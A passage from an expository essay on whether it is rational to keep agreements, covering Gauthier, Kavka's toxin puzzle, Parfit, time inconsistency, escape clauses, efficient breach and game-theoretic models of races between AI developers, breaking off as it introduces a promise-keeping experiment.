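In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier argued that the farmer would do better as a "constrained maximiser" than as a "straightforward maximiser". A straightforward maximiser always does what he expects to benefit him most at the time, while a constrained maximiser is willing to cooperate and passes up chances to exploit people who cooperate with her.

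A constrained maximiser cooperates only under certain conditions, though. *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (Mintoff, 1993) quotes the book's definition. She must expect the joint plan, if everyone follows it, to give her at least as much as she would get if everyone acted separately, and close to her share under a fair bargain. She then estimates how many of the others will cooperate, and joins in only if she still expects to do better than if nobody did. If Marta were a constrained maximiser, discovering that two neighbours were watering at night would not automatically free her to water her own lawn. She would first have to conclude that the others' partial restraint left her no better off than if nobody held back.

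Gauthier began with people whose dispositions are completely visible. *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (HajiAliAkbari, 2021) sets out the two arguments he compared. The first is that a straightforward maximiser can't lose, since he cooperates when that benefits him and exploits others when that benefits him more. This argument fails among transparent people because they can see his disposition and won't make agreements with him, so he has none to exploit. The second argument is that constrained maximisers get the benefits of cooperating with each other, and it still holds.

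Real people are neither transparent nor opaque, and Gauthier called them "translucent". For them he worked out a condition in terms of four payoffs. Exploiting someone is worth 1, mutual cooperation *u″*, mutual non-cooperation *u′*, and cooperating with someone who exploits you 0, with 1 > *u″* > *u′* > 0. He also needed three quantities to describe the population:

- *p* is the probability that two constrained maximisers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
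- *q* is the probability that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one will fail to recognise him, while he recognises and exploits her.
- *r* is the proportion of constrained maximisers in the population.

Everyone starts from *u′*. A constrained maximiser meets another one with probability *r*, and with probability *p* they gain *u″* − *u′* each. She meets a straightforward maximiser with probability 1 − *r*, and with probability *q* he reduces her payoff from *u′* to 0. She can therefore expect *u′* + *rp*(*u″* − *u′*) − (1 − *r*)*qu′*. A straightforward maximiser gains only by exploiting constrained ones, so he can expect *u′* + *rq*(1 − *u′*). Her expectation is higher than his when

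*p*/*q* > (1 − *u′*)/(*u″* − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*u′*/[*r*(*u″* − *u′*)].

The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating. The second term measures the danger from straightforward maximisers and grows as they become more common.

Suppose that *u″* is 2/3, *u′* is 1/3, and half the population are constrained maximisers. The first term is then (2/3)/(1/3), or 2, and the second is (1/2 × 1/3)/(1/2 × 1/3), or 1, so *p*/*q* has to be above 3 for a constrained maximiser to do better than a straightforward one. If *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.2, both can expect 0.4. If *p* rises to 0.8, the constrained maximiser can expect about 0.43 and the straightforward one still gets 0.4. If *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.25, the straightforward maximiser does better, with about 0.42 against 0.375.

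The case for being trustworthy therefore depends on how well people can read each other. Since exploiting someone always brings a larger gain than cooperating, the first term is always greater than 1, and *p* has to exceed *q* in any population for trustworthiness to be worthwhile. An honest person whom nobody can tell from a knave gets no benefit from being honest, so she has good reason to make herself easy to read and to get better at reading others. But a knave also has good reason to learn how honest people look and talk, and doing so raises *q*.

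The required ratio also depends on how many people are constrained. With the same payoffs, it is about 2.1 if nine people in ten are constrained, but 11 if only one in ten is. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argued that this is a serious problem for Gauthier. The formula treats *r* as fixed, which is reasonable for one newcomer joining a population that simply follows rules. If everyone else is also choosing rationally, *r* depends on their choices, which in turn depend on *r*. Franssen concluded that Gauthier's argument doesn't show constrained maximisation to be a rational strategic choice between rational people.

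### The toxin puzzle

Even if it pays to be the kind of person who keeps agreements, someone who reasons well might not be able to become one just by deciding to. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) is the classic illustration. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, a reliable brain scanner finds that you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which will be in your bank account by ten in the morning, hours before the time for drinking.

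You would suffer a day's illness for a million dollars. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin won't change that, so you won't drink it. You know this now, and if you plan to form the intention tonight and change your mind in the morning, you don't intend to drink. Kavka also rules out ways of forcing yourself, such as hiring a hypnotist or signing a contract that gives all your money to your least favourite political party if you don't drink.

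Kavka thought intentions were more like dispositions to act, based on reasons for the act itself, than commands people give themselves. If they were commands, you could issue one at a minute to midnight and collect the money. On his view, the money gives you a reason to *intend* to drink the toxin but no reason to *drink* it. Intentions resemble beliefs in that you can't form one just because it would be useful. Alfred Mele notes in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* that most commentators concentrated on whether the intention would be rational, but he thinks the puzzle raises harder questions about what intending is.

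The farmer is in nearly the same position. He benefits because his neighbour believes he intends to help her, and he already has that benefit by the time he has to do the work. One difference from the toxin case is that someone is waiting for him to act. That matters a great deal morally, but it would not change the decision of a farmer who cares only about his own crops.

### Resolute choice, regret and useful irrationality

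The American philosopher Edward McClennen thought the farmer could stick to his plan. He discussed Gauthier's book in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* and developed his own theory in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A "sophisticated" chooser predicts what she will want to do later and rejects any plan she won't want to carry out, so she gets neither the million dollars nor help with her harvest. A "resolute" chooser adopts the plan with the best overall result and then carries it out because she adopted it, even if she would choose differently if she were deciding afresh.

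McClennen rejects separability, the principle that a person should choose at each point in a plan as she would if her life had started there. Under separability, the farmer whose crops are already in has no reason to help his neighbour harvest. McClennen argued that an agent who drops the principle does better by her own standards, both when she makes the plan and when she carries it out, because a separable chooser would never have reached that point. The claim about carrying out the plan is weaker, because by then the farmer already has the help, and he can't learn what he would lose by stopping now from a comparison with someone who never got it.

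Michael Bratman, who wrote an influential modern account of intention, thinks that resolute choice goes too far. He agrees that plans need some stability, since people who reconsidered everything would get little done, but he thinks an agent may drop a plan when circumstances favour dropping it, unless she would later regret it. Bratman imagines a pianist who decides to drink only one glass of wine with dinner because a second spoils his playing. When a friend offers a second glass, the pianist wants it more than he wants to play well. Bratman thinks he should refuse because he can foresee that he will regret drinking it.

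In the toxin case, by contrast, if you somehow formed the intention and got the money, you could leave the vial on the table and tomorrow evening you would be rich, healthy and without regret. Bratman therefore thinks you needn't drink it. His condition works well for diets and deadlines, where the person who made the plan is also the one who suffers if it fails. It helps much less with a commitment to somebody else. Once the farmer is in Florida with the proceeds of his harvest, he won't regret anything unless he cares about his neighbour or his word, and in the story he cares about neither. Marta might well regret watering her lawn if the well ran dry in September, but she would have nothing to regret if the others' restraint kept it full.

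Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, accepted that breaking the agreement would be rational and denied that this was a paradox. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he described a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational. Threats no longer affect him, so the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Parfit held that taking the drug was rational, even though the things it makes the man do are still irrational.

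Parfit concluded that it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally. The farmer might persuade himself, by reading the right books or keeping the right company, that breaking one's word is always a mistake. In Parfit's view, he would then hold a false belief about his reasons, and returning his neighbour's help would be irrational, but he would get his crops in. This solution requires the farmer to change his belief in time and to make the change last. If he expects to lose the belief once his own harvest is in, his neighbour may expect that too and refuse to help him.

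### Gauthier's 1994 test

Gauthier wanted a theory under which the farmer doesn't need to fool himself. In *Assure and Threaten*, he developed one by trying out rules and looking for counterexamples. The first rule was that a person should do only what is compatible with his earlier sincere commitments. But suppose someone promises to meet you tomorrow whatever happens. He has forgotten that he needs the time to prepare for a very important interview, and the meeting hardly matters to you. Gauthier thought it would clearly be rational to break that promise.

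The next rule was to honour only commitments that were rational when made. Suppose a buyer offers $100 for something he should have known the owner would sell for $50. He gets the object, then realises he offered too much. Because the offer was irrational, this rule lets him keep the object and pay nothing. Nobody who knew he reasoned this way would sell him anything.

Gauthier therefore compared keeping the commitment with having made no commitment, rather than with having made the best possible one. It is rational to honour an assurance if, when the time comes, doing so leaves you better off than if you had never given it. Paying $100 passes this test if the object is worth more than $100 to the buyer, but keeping the appointment before the interview does not. When a commitment fails the test, it is rational to disregard it and do whatever is best from then on, which may still mean keeping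 it, for instance to protect your reputation.

The test also implies that you should drink the toxin, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. Gauthier pointed out that people who call this mad would readily agree to spend the night strapped to a couch with a tube in their mouth, if the billionaire accepted that as proof of intention. Deciding to drink the toxin would get you the same money without the uncomfortable night.

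In one version of the harvest story, a commitment can either pass or fail the test. Gauthier supposes that the first farmer gets 5 if he harvests alone. If his neighbour helps him and he returns the help, he gets either 8 or 0, depending on chance. If he takes her help and doesn't return it, he gets 10.

- **The assurance passes.** Luck is good, and honouring it gives him 8. He would get 10 by walking away, but 8 is more than the 5 he would have had without the assurance, so he helps.
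- **The assurance fails.** Luck is bad, and honouring it gives him 0. He would have been better off harvesting alone for 5, so he is no longer bound, and he walks away with 10.

In the second case, the farmer not only avoids a loss but does better than if everything had gone to plan, while his neighbour, who would have had 9 on her own, gets 0. The test gives no weight to her reliance on him. Most moral theories would at least require him to compensate her for some of her loss.

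She can also foresee this. The chance of good luck is 0.8, so if he will help her only when he is lucky, her expected payoff from helping him is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0, or 8, which is less than 9, so she refuses. An unconditional assurance would have been worth 10 to her and 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0, or 6.4, to him. He gets 5 because he is known to follow Gauthier's test, which was supposed to prevent this kind of loss.

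Gauthier had earlier held that a person should keep any commitment she could reasonably expect to benefit from when she made it. He gave up this view because of threats. Carrying out a threat that has failed usually leaves a person worse off than if she had never made it. Even if she had good reason to expect the threat to work, she now knows that it didn't, and Gauthier could no longer see how a rational person could ignore that. He accepted that this undermined his earlier defence of nuclear deterrence.

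His solution to the unlucky harvest was to apply the test to policies. Suppose the farmer faces ten such deals over his life, and luck is bad in two of them. A policy of giving unconditional assurances and keeping them all yields 64, while harvesting alone every time yields 50. Honouring the unlucky assurances therefore passes the test when the policy is compared with having none. A commitment still can't bind if its failure would wipe out all the benefits of the policy. This seems a sensible repair, but the result depends a lot on who decides what the policy was. A promisor who wants to get out of a burdensome commitment can treat it as a one-off, and nothing in the theory shows that he is wrong.

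Even when applied to policies, the test gives little support to promises that bring the promisor no benefit. In Ross's case of the dying man, the trustee secretly promises to pass on some property. Keeping the promise takes some trouble, so it leaves him slightly worse off than if he had refused to make it. He therefore fails the test unless a general policy of accepting such trusts has benefited him, but nobody else knows that he accepted this one.

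### Whether a good disposition makes each act rational

The main objection to Gauthier is that, although it may well be best to be a person who keeps agreements, the act of keeping one has its own consequences, and in these cases they are worse than the consequences of breaking it. Stephen Darwall identifies the disputed step in Gauthier's earlier theory, where Gauthier argues that agents should accept constrained maximisation because they do better if they accept it, and then concludes that it is the *correct* theory of what to do. Parfit accepts that a false theory could be the best one to believe. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* also examines the step from saying it is rational to acquire a disposition to saying it is rational to act on it.

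Parfit (2001) used a story to test the claim that it is always rational to act on a disposition that it was rational to acquire. In the story, people can partly read each other's dispositions. You regularly threaten to set off a bomb unless I do as you say, and you always carry out your threats. My only way to avoid becoming your slave is to become someone who ignores threats, so I do. Then, in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. The claim implies that I should keep the coconut and die. Gauthier once accepted this, but he later held that acting on the disposition is rational only if having it has actually made my life go better, so I can hand over the coconut.

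The revision deals with the bomb case, but the original objection also applies to the later view. When luck is good, the farmer's disposition has made his life go better, but he would still get 10 by leaving and only 8 by staying to help.

Gauthier replied that the objectors had made rationality self-defeating. They hold that a perfectly rational person should try to become less rational to get what a rational person wants. He thought it would be a mistake to prefer their account of rational deliberation if another avoids this problem. He expected them to answer that belief works the same way, since a false belief can benefit the person who holds it and still be false. But beliefs are judged by their truth, which doesn't depend on what is good for the believer, and Gauthier saw no reason to suppose that individual actions have a similar standard. In his view, whether a way of deliberating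 is rational depends on how well a person's life goes if she uses it, including the opportunities it opens up, such as the neighbour's help. An action is rational if it results from rational deliberation.

This reply is better than it may first appear, but it probably doesn't settle the matter. A critic can say that actions do have a standard, which is what will happen from now on if the agent does one thing rather than another. It also isn't obvious that a theory is wrong because people who follow it sometimes do badly. If the billionaire paid a million dollars to anyone who sincerely believed that 7 + 5 is 13, people who were good at arithmetic would do badly too, and nobody would revise arithmetic. Gauthier would say that this example is about belief, so the argument returns to whether action is relevantly different from belief.

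In *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, the economist Robert Sugden offers another reading of constrained maximisation, as a form of team reasoning in which people ask "what should *we* do?" and then do their part. As a pair, the two farmers do better by helping each other than by harvesting alone, and each farmer's part includes helping after he has been helped. This explains why he returns the help without appealing to a useful disposition. But the Foole can ask why he should think as a member of the pair once his own crops are in, and an agent who cares only about his own goals may have no answer.

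Gauthier and Parfit would both advise the farmer in spring to become someone who will really return his neighbour's help. They disagree only about what he should do if, once his own harvest is in, he finds that he is able to leave without helping her. Parfit thinks he would then have most reason to leave, and Gauthier thinks leaving would be a mistake. His neighbour can decide whether to help him without settling that dispute, but she needs to know whether he is likely to decide, in the week between his harvest and hers, that he has most reason to leave.

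## Economic models of breach, repeated dealing and escape clauses

Gauthier's farmer was about to retire to Florida, so he would never need his neighbour again. Most people who make agreements do expect to deal with each other again, and economists have worked out how far that expectation can do the work of a sense of obligation. They usually start from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to keep an agreement or break it. Suppose that only Marta and the tomato grower share the well, and that every June they agree not to water their lawns. Their payoffs for one summer might look like this, with Marta's first:

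| | He keeps the agreement | He breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Marta keeps it** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Marta breaks it** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If he keeps the agreement, Marta gets 5 by watering and 3 by holding back. If he breaks it, she gets 1 by watering and 0 by holding back. She does better by watering whatever he does, and the same is true for him. Two people who care only about these payoffs will therefore both water and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

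### How repeated dealing can sustain an agreement

Now suppose they face this choice every summer, and each of them keeps the agreement until the other breaks it, then never keeps it again. Game theorists call this a grim trigger strategy. Marta's discount factor, δ, is what one unit of payoff next summer is worth to her now. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 10 next summer is worth 9 now.

If Marta always keeps the agreement, she gets 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). If she breaks it, she gets 5 this summer and 1 every summer after that, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ) in total. Keeping it is at least as good if

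3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ has to be at least 0.5. With *T* for the temptation payoff of 5, *R* for the reward of 3 and *P* for the punishment payoff of 1, the general condition is

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

The payoff of 0 does not appear in the condition because it goes to the person who gets cheated. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, give an equivalent condition for two countries that have agreed to lower their trade barriers.

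Marta recalculates every summer, and the threat of losing the agreement makes keeping it the better choice. This result therefore doesn't show that she would keep her word if a fresh calculation favoured breaking it. The condition also doesn't guarantee cooperation, because two neighbours who each expect the other to water will both water every year, however patient they are.

The agreement becomes fragile when one of them expects it to end soon. Suppose Marta would value next summer's payoff at 0.9 of this summer's, but there is an even chance that her neighbour will sell his house before then. Her effective discount factor is 0.45, so she waters. If they both know which summer will be the last, the agreement may never get started. Neither has any reason to hold back in the last summer, so neither has anything to lose by watering in the one before it, and the same reasoning applies to every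 earlier summer. An uncertain ending avoids this. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race game between two companies that lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one, so no player knows that a round is the last.

Marta's neighbour also has to notice when she cheats, which is hard in a dry summer because the well drops anyway. Suppose he discovers a breach with probability *q*. Marta gains 2 now by watering. If he finds out, she loses 2 in every later summer, a loss worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today. She keeps the agreement only if 2 ≤ 2*q*δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/(1 + *q*). Cheating is therefore more attractive when *q* is low, and those are the occasions Hume's sensible knave picks. If the neighbour always notices, the threshold for δ is the original 0.5. It rises to 0.8 if he notices a quarter of the time, and to about 0.91 if he notices a tenth of the time.

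### Time inconsistency

Fresh calculations can cause trouble even when the person making them is not selfish, as Marta is, but wants the best for everyone. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed this in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. Their policymaker shares society's goals and correctly predicts what each decision will do from then on, yet choosing the best action every time still leads to a worse result than following a rule. The article helped win the two economists the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics.

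One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best for nobody to build. Once people have built houses there, the best course is to protect them with dams and levees, even though these are expensive, so a government that always does what is best will do that. People foresee this and build the houses. If they had known that the government would never protect them, they would have lived somewhere else. Patents raise the same problem. Once someone has invented a drug, it would be best to let everyone copy it, but people would invent less if they expected the government to allow this.

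Their main example is inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. In an invented example, the natural rate is 5%, and each percentage point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by one point. Each point of unemployment counts as 4 units of harm to society, and the harm from inflation is half the square of the inflation rate.

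If everyone expects zero inflation and the central bank delivers it, the harm is 20, all from unemployment. If the bank instead allowed 4% inflation, unemployment would fall to 1% and the total harm would be 12, with 8 from inflation and 4 from unemployment. But people who understand this will expect 4% inflation from the start, and then it no longer reduces unemployment. The harm is then 8 from inflation and 20 from unemployment, or 28. The bank can't get back to 20 by returning to zero inflation, because while people still expect 4%, that would push unemployment up to 9% and the harm to 36. The bank has chosen the best available action at every point, yet everyone is worse off than if it had been unable to depart from zero inflation.

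Kydland and Prescott stressed that the bank takes the whole future into account, so it isn't short-sighted. But it can't go back and change the expectations that people formed by predicting its decision. Smart's impartial promisor would face the same problem. His desert island case avoids it because the promise was secret, so nobody's plans depended on how such promisors decide. Public commitments are nearly always more like the flood plain case, where people plan around the decision they expect.

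A rule also needs something to keep its maker from abandoning it. If a few families build on the flood plain despite the government's announcement that it won't protect them, refusing protection does them no good and may be cruel. A law against building there avoids this choice, which is probably why governments tend to prefer such laws to a promise to withhold protection.

### Leaving room for new information

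Strict rules work badly when they cannot cover everything that may happen. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) studied how tightly a person should bind herself when she expects both temptation and useful new information, and only she will be able to tell them apart.

Their main case is someone deciding how much of a fixed sum to spend now and how much to save. She learns how much she needs the money, θ, only when it is time to spend it. When she plans ahead, she wants to maximise θ*U*(*c*) + *W*(*k*), where *c* is what she spends, *k* is what she saves, and *U* and *W* measure her satisfaction from each. When the time comes, she instead maximises θ*U*(*c*) + β*W*(*k*), where β is less than 1, so she gives her savings too little weight. Dividing by β shows that she behaves exactly like an unbiased person whose need is θ/β.

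Suppose β is 0.8 and her need can't be higher than 1.5. If her real need is 1, she will want to spend as much as an unbiased person with a need of 1.25, and an observer couldn't tell the two apart by their spending. If her real need is 1.4, she will want to spend as if it were 1.75, which is above the maximum. Whenever her real need is above 0.8 × 1.5, or 1.2, she will want to spend more than any unbiased person would. A spending limit therefore loses no useful flexibility in that range, and the best limit starts to bind at a need slightly below 1.2.

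Amador and his co-authors proved that the best commitment always includes a minimum level of savings. Under a fairly mild condition on how likely the different needs are, she should be free to choose anything above that minimum. The minimum should be higher when temptation is stronger. In a simpler version with only two possible needs, it is best to leave her no choice at all if temptation is strong enough. If the needs are 0.8 and 1.2, for example, this happens when β is two-thirds or lower. Amador and his co-authors suggest that the same reasoning could support spending caps on governments, if administrations value public spending even more than citizens do.

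This is a useful alternative to an absolute promise or one with a vague exception for changed circumstances. Marta could promise to water for at most ten minutes a week and decide for herself when the garden needs it. She wouldn't have to justify each use of the hose, and her neighbours would only have to check the total. However, the mathematics covers a person bound only to herself, and the neighbours would also care how much water ten minutes uses.

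The trade-off depends on the saver's need to spend being private. Amador and colleagues point out that if an outsider could observe and verify that need, the saver could sign a contract that let her spend more only when she needed to, and temptation would not make her worse off.

### Paying to escape

Rosendorff and Milner wanted to explain why almost all trade agreements let a country temporarily raise barriers that it has promised to keep low. They argued that these escape clauses can make an agreement last, even though they seem to weaken it. Because other countries can't verify a country's reasons for using an escape clause, Rosendorff and Milner's solution was to attach a penalty to its use.

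In their model, two governments repeatedly choose their trade barriers, and pressure from domestic firms for protection varies unpredictably. In most years a government gains little by defecting. Occasionally the pressure is so strong that the government would rather lose the agreement than resist. An escape clause lets it instead raise barriers for one period, pay a cost *k*, and then return to cooperation without retaliation.

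The payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma illustrate this. Suppose two countries have a discount factor of 0.7, and one of them has a crisis in one year out of ten, when defecting would bring it 11 instead of the usual 5. In a crisis it gains 8 by defecting, but if the agreement collapses it loses 2 in every later year, worth about 4.7 today. Because the gain is larger than the loss, it defects in the first crisis and the agreement ends.

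If the agreement adds an escape clause that costs 3, the country gets 11 − 3, or 8, in a crisis and keeps the agreement, which averages 3.5 a year from then on. This is worth about 16.2 in total, compared with about 13.3 for open defection, so the country does better by using the clause. In an ordinary year it could gain only 2 by defecting, so spending 3 to escape would leave it worse off. Its partner gets nothing in crisis years but still benefits from having the clause. At the outset, the partner can expect a total of 9 with the clause and about 7.9 without it, while the crisis-prone country can expect about 11.7 with it and 10.9 without it.

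An escape clause works only if the cost of using it is neither too low nor too high. In this illustration, if the cost were less than 2, the country would be tempted to use the clause every year, and the agreement would do almost nothing. If it were more than about 5.3, the country would ignore the clause and openly break the agreement in a crisis. Rosendorff and Milner noted that under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a government using the formal escape clause had to compensate the exporting country or face equivalent retaliation. Anti-dumping duties, which a government imposes after accusing foreign firms of selling too cheaply, cost less to use, and governments had invoked them more than two thousand times since 1970. This fits the theory, though Rosendorff and Milner offered it as a supporting fact and not as a test.

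A priced clause has the big advantage that nobody needs to judge whether the crisis was real. An international body only has to check that the country paid and tell the others. But the price measures how much the promisor wants to escape, not whether escaping is better for everyone. If Marta and her neighbours could water their gardens by paying £50 into a repair fund for the well, a rich household might pay every week to keep its lawn green, while a poor one might let its vegetables die. The price also doesn't correct a promisor who has misjudged her situation.

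### An illustration of an unreliable calculation

Even an honest promisor can make that kind of mistake often enough to matter. Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that breaking a commitment would truly be better in 10% of the cases where the question comes up. The promisor recognises 90% of those cases, but she also wrongly concludes that breaking would be better in 30% of the others.

Suppose breaking a commitment is better in 10 of 100 cases, and the person deciding recognises 9 of them. She also wrongly judges that breaking is better in 27 of the other 90. She therefore breaks the commitment 36 times and is right in 9 of them, or 25%. If a justified breach gains 10 and an unjustified one loses 5, her average result per breach is 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 5, or −1.25. She would do better never to break a commitment, even though she recognises 9 of the 10 cases where she should.

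If she raised false alarms in only 10% of the other cases, she would be right 9 times out of 18, and the average result would be +2.5. She would break even at a false-alarm rate of 20%. Spotting more of the genuine cases would help much less. If she recognised all 10 but still raised false alarms in 30% of the other cases, the average would be about −0.95.

Self-interest also encourages false alarms, which is a strong argument for outside review. Suppose she may break the commitment only if a reviewer agrees, and the reviewer judges no better than she does. If their errors are independent, they will both approve about 8 of the 10 justified breaches and about 8 of the 90 unjustified ones. Half the breaches that go ahead are now justified, and the average result rises from −1.25 to +2.5. A reviewer who works from her figures or needs her goodwill will make many of the same mistakes, so the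 review may add very little.

The case against recalculating also depends on how rare justified breaches are. With the original error rates, if breaking were truly better half the time, her judgments in favor of breaking would be right 75% of the time, and acting on them would gain 6.25 on average. Breaking is more likely to be justified when a commitment was badly drafted or has outlived its circumstances, so such a commitment deserves less protection from recalculation than one that still fits.

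### Efficient breach

When a seller breaks a contract, an English or American court will usually order her to pay the buyer enough to leave him as well off as if she had delivered the goods, rather than make her deliver them. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1897 that the duty to keep a contract at common law means "a prediction that you must ...", and nothing else. Richard Posner, a judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, argued in the 1970s that the law should not discourage a breach when the party who breaches gains more than the other party loses, as long as she compensates him.

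Suppose a dealer agrees to sell a table for £100 to a buyer who values it at £120. Before delivery, a second buyer, who values it at £160, offers £150. If the dealer keeps to the contract, she gets £100 and the first buyer gains £20. If she sells to the second buyer and pays the first £20 in damages, she keeps £130, which is £30 more. The first buyer still gains £20 and the second gains £10, so nobody is worse off and the table goes to the person who values it most.

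The argument works only if the court measures the first buyer's loss correctly. If the table matches one his grandmother owned, it might be worth £165 to him, but the court would probably look at the price of similar tables and still award £20. He then loses £45, while the dealer and the second buyer together gain only £40. It also isn't obvious why the dealer should get the extra £30. She could have delivered the table and let the first buyer sell it on to the second for £150. Which is better overall depends mainly on how hard it would be for the dealer, compared with the first buyer, to find the second buyer and make the sale.

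Seana Shiffrin, whose account of promising emphasises equal respect, objected in 2007 that the doctrine conflicts with the morality of promises. In her view, a dealer who promises to deliver a table owes the buyer the table and can't decide on her own to give him money instead. Doing so is wrong even if the buyer loses nothing. Shiffrin thought the law shouldn't encourage people to treat their promises as options to perform or pay, because a legal culture that does so makes it harder for them to keep their moral commitments. She didn't think the law must enforce every moral duty, however.

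Daniel Markovits and Alan Schwartz replied in 2011 that this misreads what commercial parties promise. A contract between businesses is usually a promise either to deliver the goods or to pay the buyer their value to him. Buyers accept this because it lets sellers charge less. On this view, a dealer who pays instead of delivering has kept her promise and committed no breach.

This reply is convincing for two companies whose lawyers know the rules on damages and have set the price accordingly. It is much weaker for someone who buys a table from a neighbour and has never heard of expectation damages. Whether the reply succeeds should depend on what the parties actually understood, so Shiffrin and her critics may disagree more about what contracts usually say than about promises. Experiments could test whether people judge a breach less harshly when the contract puts a price on it. Neither side's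 argument does much to help someone who has made a public pledge, such as a manifesto commitment, because no court will assess the damages and such pledges rarely offer compensation as an alternative.

### Models of AI races

Researchers have also used game theory to study competition between AI developers, though the prisoner's dilemma may not describe the real companies. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of what happens if developers make no agreement. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds,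 where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

Suppose there are *n* teams, and none knows its own capability or anyone else's. If one team reduces its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing to a rival is worth *se*. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), capped at 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and the maximum enmity of *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If the enmity between the two teams is halved, both choose full safety and the risk disappears.

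Less intuitively, information makes the race more dangerous. With two hostile teams and μ = 1, the risk rises from 50% to about 67%, whether each team knows only its own capability or every team's.

Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements only briefly, as a way out of this race to the bottom, but the value of an agreement can be calculated from their assumptions. If both hostile teams promised full safety and kept the promise, each could expect a payoff of 0.5, instead of 0.25 in the race. A team that secretly reduced its safety to about 0.82 would get 0.54 and leave its rival with 0.33. The gain from cheating is small compared with what both would lose if the agreement collapsed, so repeated dealing could easily sustain the agreement. But the model contains only one race, so the rival has no later round in which to respond.

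*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds commitments to a model of a race with many rounds. In each round, two developers choose to act safely or unsafely. Safe development costs more, and unsafe development is faster by a factor of *s*. Whoever finishes first wins a large prize, but an unsafe developer loses everything with probability *p*.

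When the prize is much larger than the other payoffs, two unsafe developers earn it *s* times as fast as two safe ones but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. They do better than the safe pair if (1 − *p*)*s* is more than 1. When *s* is 1.5, this means the risk *p* must be below about 33%. When the risk is above about 78%, developers who imitate whoever is doing well will mostly end up safe without any help. The range between these levels resembles the prisoner's dilemma, because both developers would do better if both were safe, but imitation leads them to abandon safety.

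Before the race, developers in this model can commit to safety, but the commitment takes effect only if both agree. If a developer commits and then acts unsafely, its partner can slow it by giving up some of its own speed, or an outside institution can slow it. A developer that never commits faces no punishment. In simulations of 100 developers, this system generally produced more safety in the middle range than punishment without commitments. It also left developers free to take risks where risk-taking is beneficial in the model, whereas punishing all unsafe behaviour suppressed those risks too when the punishment was effective and barely slowed the punisher. When punishment was less effective, some developers committed and then acted unsafely.

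The most successful strategy in much of the middle range was a conditional commitment backed by a sanction. Developers using it acted safely with partners who had also committed, punished those who cheated, and acted unsafely with everyone else. However, Han and colleagues assume that a developer can see when its partner cheats and that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. When they claim that unsafe development is sometimes better for everyone, they therefore count only the developers, not other people their products might harm. Including those people would narrow the range in which risk-taking is beneficial and weaken the case for letting developers stay outside the agreement unpunished.

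More recent models return to a danger that all developers share. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates how much of the pressure to race comes from impatience, from competition for the prize, and from each developer bearing only part of the danger it creates. It also describes a result by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. Another model it summarises, Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), has two firms choose how fast to advance towards a safety threshold that rises over time. A low risk of disaster can sustain a permanent race, while a high risk rules one out. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace.

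That last result seems to contradict Armstrong and his co-authors, who found that knowing about capabilities increases the danger. The results probably differ because the firms can use the knowledge for different things. In a single race without agreements, a team can use it only to judge how close its rival is and so how much safety to give up. Firms trying to hold each other to a slower pace need it to detect cheating, just as Marta's neighbour needs to know why the well is dropping.

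These models assume that developers choose or copy whatever benefits them most, but people may not behave that way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human players responded to their opponent's previous move and were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. A promise to stay safe as long as the other side does would then be most likely to be broken when one side starts to fall behind, even if both sides have kept it until then.

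## Experiments on promise-keeping and on judging those who break promises

Gauthier's farmer has already had his neighbour's help, has no reputation to protect and will never see her again. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) put students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in much the same position by having each play a game once with an anonymous partner from the other side of the classroom.

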